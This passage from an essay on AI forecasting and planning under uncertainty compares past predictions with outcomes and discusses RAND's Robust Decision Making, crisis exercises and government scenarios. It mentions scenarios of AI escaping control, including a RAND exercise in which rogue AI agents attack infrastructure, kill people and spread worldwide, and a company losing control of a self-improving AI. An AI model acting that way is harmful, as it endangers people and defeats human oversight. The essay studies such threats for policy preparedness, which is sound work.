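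| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

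Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were more optimistic than most. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months typically took six to eighteen months. Even AI 2027 forecast that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

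The misses in the table are less independent than they look. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and that he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. That one mistake would have made a person's forecasts too low for benchmarks, time horizons and revenue. The table also mostly compares one central estimate with one outcome, which shows the direction of an error but gives little evidence of whether forecasters' ranges were wide enough. Three outcomes fell within Todd's ranges, and two came much sooner.

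His verdict on company leaders depends on treating a late success as a near miss. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades prominent public predictions by their deadlines, and by September only one of the five it had settled, the Olympiad gold, had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021. A reader who had believed the most excited forecasters would have done badly too, though five famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the boldest ones. Lee writes that the annual State of AI Report, whose latest edition predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, graded its own ten predictions for the previous year as two right, five partly right and three wrong.

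Superforecasters came last in Todd's comparison, while experts did worse than forecasters in Steinhardt's contests, so a reader has little reason to defer to either group in general. Both groups expected AI's abilities to grow too slowly, and that is a more reliable lesson than which group did better. Most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

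### Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. According to the AI 2027 website, he correctly predicted models that reason step by step, American export controls on AI chips and training runs that cost $100 million. Williams, who is sceptical of fast takeoff, counts the story in favour of the people he disagrees with, and links to an evaluation on the forum LessWrong that also found it surprisingly accurate. Kokotajlo concedes that he mostly got the direction of social effects wrong, so his success was limited to technology and policy.

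His reputation could still be partly due to selection. If fifty people had each written a bold scenario in 2021, and each had a 5 percent chance of matching events well by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92 percent. By 2025 people would have been reading the lucky scenario and would have forgotten the rest. No one kept a list of scenarios from 2021, so we can't tell how many failed.

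Testing a forecaster again after people have singled him out deals with this problem. AI 2027 is such a test, because Kokotajlo was already known for the earlier scenario when he published it. Its account of early 2026 was good, and by August events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of its pace, according to his own group. Luck alone would not usually produce two good results in a row, so he is probably skilled at predicting how AI companies and their products develop over one to five years.

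The 2021 scenario ends before AI takes over its own research, and the dates AI 2027 gives for an intelligence explosion have not yet arrived. Kokotajlo therefore has no better record on the fourth and fifth steps than Erdil or anyone else.

### Does a good record transfer?

Forecasters are *well calibrated* if the things they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. *False Dichotomy Alert*, by Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, describes the conditions under which superforecasters showed this skill. The superforecasters competed in tournaments for American intelligence agencies, with more than 400 questions over four years. The organisers chose questions that would resolve soon and that experts considered between 10 and 90 percent likely. The superforecasting programme's Brier scores were 25 to 70 percent lower than those of its rivals.

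Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefit of their methods to shrink toward zero as events become rarer, and they say nobody has tested at what point this happens. A forecast of 2.3 percent on a question about AI and mathematics three years ahead was already outside the conditions in which superforecasters had proved themselves. The last step from AGI to superintelligence is even further outside those conditions, because it may lie many years ahead, nobody has seen a similar event, and forecasters get no feedback from smaller versions of it.

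The question is also conditional, since it only arises if AGI exists. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that people still need to learn how their performance declines on conditional and other unusual ones. An AI forecaster's answer to this question would therefore be untested too.

A more specific reason to doubt that the record transfers is that AI beat the forecasts in Todd's table while companies were also buying enormous numbers of chips and hiring more staff. Someone could have predicted every benchmark and revenue figure correctly by extending the trend since 2024, without having a view on whether better software can keep accelerating when the supply of chips does not grow. Erdil's doubts about that step are consistent with predicting high scores on FrontierMath.

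The record still has some bearing on the later steps. The rule that trends usually slow down has recently failed several times in this field, so on its own it is now a weaker reason to doubt a lasting speed-up. The progress in mathematics is also evidence against the idea that AI will stall near the human level in subjects where a computer can check the answer.

The same record should therefore change a reader's credence by different amounts for different steps. She might reasonably think the run of early results four times as probable if AGI and the automation of research are coming by 2030 as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, that ratio would raise a credence of 30 percent to 63. The results are only slightly more probable if the speed-up lasts than if it doesn't. A ratio of 1.2 would raise a credence of 30 percent only to 34. Both ratios are judgements, but using the larger one for both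 claims would be hard to defend.

Even the most aggressive forecasters have recently underestimated the speed of automation. In November, after METR's findings at Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher into 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Readers who still put the chance of automating AI research by 2030 at a few percent should raise that figure a lot. They can still think superintelligence is unlikely to follow soon afterwards, provided that they have an argument about the later steps, such as the shortage of chips for experiments, and are not relying on a general expectation that AI will disappoint.

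## Planning without an agreed probability: scenario exercises and robust decisions

Governments have to make decisions about AI before forecasters agree. One well-informed researcher recently put the chance of an intelligence explosion within three years at 10 to 20 percent, and another put it at over 50 percent. Planners dealing with climate change and terrorism have also had to spend money without knowing the odds. Researchers at RAND developed a method called *Robust Decision Making* for such cases of deep uncertainty.

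### Looking for the futures in which a plan fails

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, call the usual approach "predict-then-act". Analysts settle on a best forecast and then recommend the plan that does best if the forecast is right. When people dispute the forecast, they may argue about it endlessly, or choose a plan that fails because the future turns out differently. Robust Decision Making starts from the plan instead:

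1. The people involved set out their goals, their options and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They work out what the futures in which the plan fails have in common.
4. They compare ways to fix the weakness, and repeat the process until the decision-makers settle on a plan.

In 2005 a water agency in Southern California wrote a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND later tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and in about 120 of them it cost at least 20 percent more than the agency had estimated. Costs were this high when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 percent, less of that rain reached the groundwater, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If the agency checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted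 when the gap grew too large, the number of high-cost futures fell to about 30. The agency adopted these checks along with more recycling and water storage, which reduced the number to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change accepted the new plan.

The test showed what would make the original plan fail, which was enough to improve it. The plan's 120 failures in 200 futures don't mean it had a 60 percent chance of failing, because nobody had said that the futures were equally likely.

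An invented example shows how robust decision-making differs from maximising expected value. A government can wait, start a full emergency programme now, or make cheap preparations and expand them if it sees warning signs. The costs include any damage from superintelligence.

| Plan | Cost if superintelligence arrives soon | Cost if it does not | Expected cost at 15% | Expected cost at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
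| Wait | 20 | 0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Full programme now | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Prepare and watch | 9 | 1 | 2.2 | 5.4 |

To minimise expected cost, the government needs a probability. At 5 percent it should wait, and at 70 percent it should start the full programme. To find a robust plan, it can instead compare how much more each plan could cost than the best plan for the outcome that occurs. That excess could reach 14 for waiting and 6 for the full programme, but no more than 3 for preparing and watching. Preparing and watching also has the lowest expected cost at any probability between about 8 and 62 percent, so people whose estimates differ widely within that range can still agree on it.

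Real cases are harder because the method needs a model that connects plans with results, and nobody has a trusted one for superintelligence. The existing takeoff simulations could still help. Suppose a government's licensing system for large training runs would take effect a year after the first automated coder appears. In 26 percent of the AI Futures Model's runs with Lifland's settings, superintelligence arrives within that year, so the licences come too late. Even an analyst who doubts the 26 percent could check whether those runs mostly involve AI that quickly gets better at choosing experiments, and whether passing the law in advance would solve the problem.

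### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

For AGI, RAND has used a simpler method, the "Day After AGI" exercises, in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours discussing an AI crisis, usually playing senior members of the US National Security Council. Girven, who works on the exercises, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". In one scenario, China announces a $200 billion project to build AGI within a year, while an American company says it already has AGI and asks the US government for help.

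Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency. They think the effects of AGI are so uncertain that American policy will mostly develop in response to crises, so the government should have plans ready. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible and are spreading through computer systems worldwide.

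The players' decisions depended mostly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help shutting down networks. A government can hardly do both at once, so the players wanted a faster way to trace AI attacks and a back channel to Beijing for such emergencies. They also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

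These measures don't depend on a forecast of superintelligence. Someone who thinks it will never arrive can still want backup systems for food, finance and health care, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. But no-regret measures still cost money and may not work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds little concrete evidence about how well such measures work against AI risks.

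The exercises are better at producing ideas than at testing them. Of the 50 players in the four runs, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. All four groups heard nearly the same story, so their similar requests are unsurprising. Smith and colleagues plan to give future players some of the capabilities that earlier players wanted, which would better test whether those capabilities help.

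### How official scenarios present superintelligence

In March 2025 about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister. According to Cass-Beggs and da Mota's *AI National Security Scenarios*, the workshop's main finding was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years.

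Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five paths for AI up to 2030: it stalls, levels off, keeps improving fast, accelerates to AGI, or goes on to superintelligence. Combining these with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers gives 30 futures. The workshop used five, and three of those include superintelligence: one with rival systems that people can control, one with a single such system, and one with a system nobody can control. They chose the five because they reveal neglected risks, so the share with superintelligence is not an estimate of its likelihood. They give no odds, but argue that even a 5 percent chance of AGI or superintelligence within five years would make it irresponsible for governments to have no plans.

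Superintelligence has a smaller role in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and include superintelligence only as a "speculative" variant of the last one. They call all four scenarios plausible and state that they assign no probabilities.

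The nine experts they interviewed expected AI in 2030 to be at about the level of the "slows" and "continues" scenarios. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match humans even within decades. A reader who sees only four plausible scenarios side by side will miss that the experts had a central expectation.

The scenario in which progress accelerates assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last, an assumption titotal criticised in AI 2027's forecast. The scenario uses it only to illustrate what acceleration could look like, which requires less evidence than predicting a date.

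The *International AI Safety Report* reprints the OECD's four main scenarios but omits the superintelligence variant, and its glossary calls AGI "hypothetical". It does give odds for faster AI progress, which is related to the middle of the chain from AGI to superintelligence. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20 percent among experts in AI forecasting and 8 percent among superforecasters. The estimate rose to 18 percent, apparently among superforecasters, when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects.

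The *International AI Safety Report* also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may lock in ineffective measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. The report calls planning for several scenarios essential, but scenarios go out of date. For example, its scenario of stalled progress has AI staying at roughly its 2025 level. The report put the length of tasks that AI could complete with 80 percent success at about half an hour, and by April 2026 it had reached three hours. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the scenario assumes.

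### The Brookings criticism and the reply

In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that planners who use scenarios often stop asking how likely something is and ask only whether it is possible and how bad it would be. They see some value in this, because thinking about possibilities can stop people from treating a small probability as zero. Before the September 11 attacks, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but thought the plot so unlikely that they didn't act.

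It can also lead them to treat a small probability as a large one. Besides committing the conjunction fallacy, people fix on the first scenario they hear and stop thinking about probability when a story frightens them. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for one meant keeping missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. They also connect the excessive alarm over Iraq's weapons with the "one percent doctrine", which held that a government must treat a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty.

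Part of their advice works badly for superintelligence. They want scenarios to change as little as possible about the world, and they give a coming "singularity" as an example of an assumption to avoid. This would exclude the disputed future before anyone has examined the evidence. The advice would be reasonable for a plan that needs only modest changes in technology, but a government that wants to know whether its plans would survive a very fast takeoff has to include one in its scenarios.

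Lempert and colleagues accept that a small set of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. They therefore test a plan in many futures first, then base the scenarios for discussion on the weaknesses they find. They consider probability at the end, by asking what someone would have to believe to choose one option over another.

RAND researchers used this approach in 2007, when the US Congress was deciding whether to renew federal support for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that renewal would cost taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that two mattered most: the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay to property owners without insurance. Both official bodies had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing. In RAND's analysis, the programme saved taxpayers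 money at almost any other level of payment. Congress went on to renew it.

This is a good answer to people who want to leave out anything they can't predict. The official analysts could not predict what Congress would do, so in practice they used zero. A planner who omits superintelligence because its odds are disputed does the same. But the answer defends Robust Decision Making better than the crisis exercises and workshops, which use a few stories written in advance. The exercises and workshops remain open to most of Montgomery and Nelson's criticism.

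### How much weight a future deserves

The probability of a future and its weight in planning are different things. A homeowner may buy fire insurance while being almost certain that her house won't burn down this year. A precaution is worth taking if

probability of the loss > cost of the precaution ÷ loss that it averts.

A precaution that averts a loss 20 times its cost is worth taking if the probability of superintelligence is above 5 percent. Someone who puts that probability at 15 percent and someone who puts it at 55 percent should both take it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. If the loss is only 3 times the cost, the threshold rises to 33 percent, and they should choose differently.

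| Loss that a precaution costing 1 averts | Pays above | Person at 15% | Person at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Takes it | Takes it |
| 5 | 20% | Refuses | Takes it |
| 3 | 33% | Refuses | Takes it |
| 1.5 | 67% | Refuses | Refuses |

More research on the odds is therefore most useful for decisions in the middle two rows. The threshold also depends on how well a precaution works. If the first precaution succeeds only half the time, it averts a loss of 10 on average, and its threshold rises to 10 percent.

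The measures in the CIGI report are justified at different probabilities. A 5 percent chance is a strong reason to write emergency plans and train officials, because both cost little. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also list a recommendation to prevent anyone in the world from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the risk tolerable. Enforcing this would cost far more and would delay the technology's benefits, so a 5 percent chance doesn't automatically justify it. It needs either a higher probability or a much larger loss.

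The calculation also shows the flaw in the one percent doctrine. A 1 percent chance of losing 20 justifies spending up to 0.2, but the doctrine treats that chance as a certainty and so would justify spending up to 20.

People may disagree about the size of the loss as much as about its probability. Someone might judge human extinction to be 10,000 times as bad as the cost of a precaution, which lowers the threshold for taking the precaution to 0.01 percent. Nobody can tell whether a credence in superintelligence should be 0.01 or 0.02 percent, and when probabilities are this small, the precaution's side effects may matter more than its cost. For example, a measure that lowers the risk from AI by 0.01 percentage points but raises the risk of an equally terrible war by the same amount has no net benefit.

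### Baseline or scenario

A planner can include superintelligence as one scenario among several if the plan can change when warning signs appear. That was the advantage of preparing and watching in the earlier example, but it disappears if the signs are easy to miss. Suppose the government has an even chance of missing them, and that if it does, it pays for its preparations and still suffers the full loss. The expected cost of preparing and watching if superintelligence arrives then rises from 9 to 15. Someone who puts the probability of superintelligence at 55 percent now does better with the full programme, while someone who puts it at 15 percent does slightly better by waiting, so they no longer agree on a plan.

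Missing the signs is a real danger, because companies control much of the evidence about how fast their research is moving. A government that wants to keep its options open may benefit more from access to that evidence than from a better forecast.

Planners should take superintelligence as their baseline if preparations must be complete before any reliable warning, and if wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly assuming it. A company about to let AI run its research without human researchers is in this position. If the AI became superintelligent within months and the company lost control of it, it would be too late to add security and controls. The company's safety plan should assume the AI will become superintelligent that quickly, even if its managers put the chance at only 10 percent.

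In most public decisions, acting on a forecast of superintelligence that proves wrong does more harm than ignoring one that proves right. Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to train fewer doctors because AI will soon replace them, and a shortage of doctors would be 10 times as bad as training doctors who aren't needed. The ministry should cut training only if it is more than 91 percent sure (10 ÷ 11) that AI will replace them. Even someone who thinks superintelligence is 55 percent likely should therefore keep training the usual number. The probability that AI will soon replace doctors is also lower than 55 percent, since hospitals could take years to adopt a superintelligent system.

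Governments can also do general planning for AI without choosing a single future. Britain's Government Office for Science published five scenarios in 2026, ranging from slower progress to a takeoff, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes the set as a "shared baseline" for government. This helps departments test their policies against the same futures, though a department that has to budget for revenue must still choose one figure.

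A government that assumed in all its plans that superintelligence was coming could waste money on unnecessary precautions. It might also neglect schools, power grids and medical training that people will need if progress slows, and pay less attention to cyberattacks and other harms that don't require superintelligence. If the expected date passed without incident, the public might ignore later warnings.

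The assumption also leaves open what kind of superintelligence to plan for. In the CIGI scenarios, planning for rival systems under human control means making agreements to prevent war, planning for a single controlled system means limiting its owner's power, and planning for an uncontrollable one means stopping anyone from building it. A government convinced that its rival was about to win a race might instead cut safety work or attack the rival's data centres. Its preparations could make a disaster more likely, as could the missiles that stood ready for a surprise attack.
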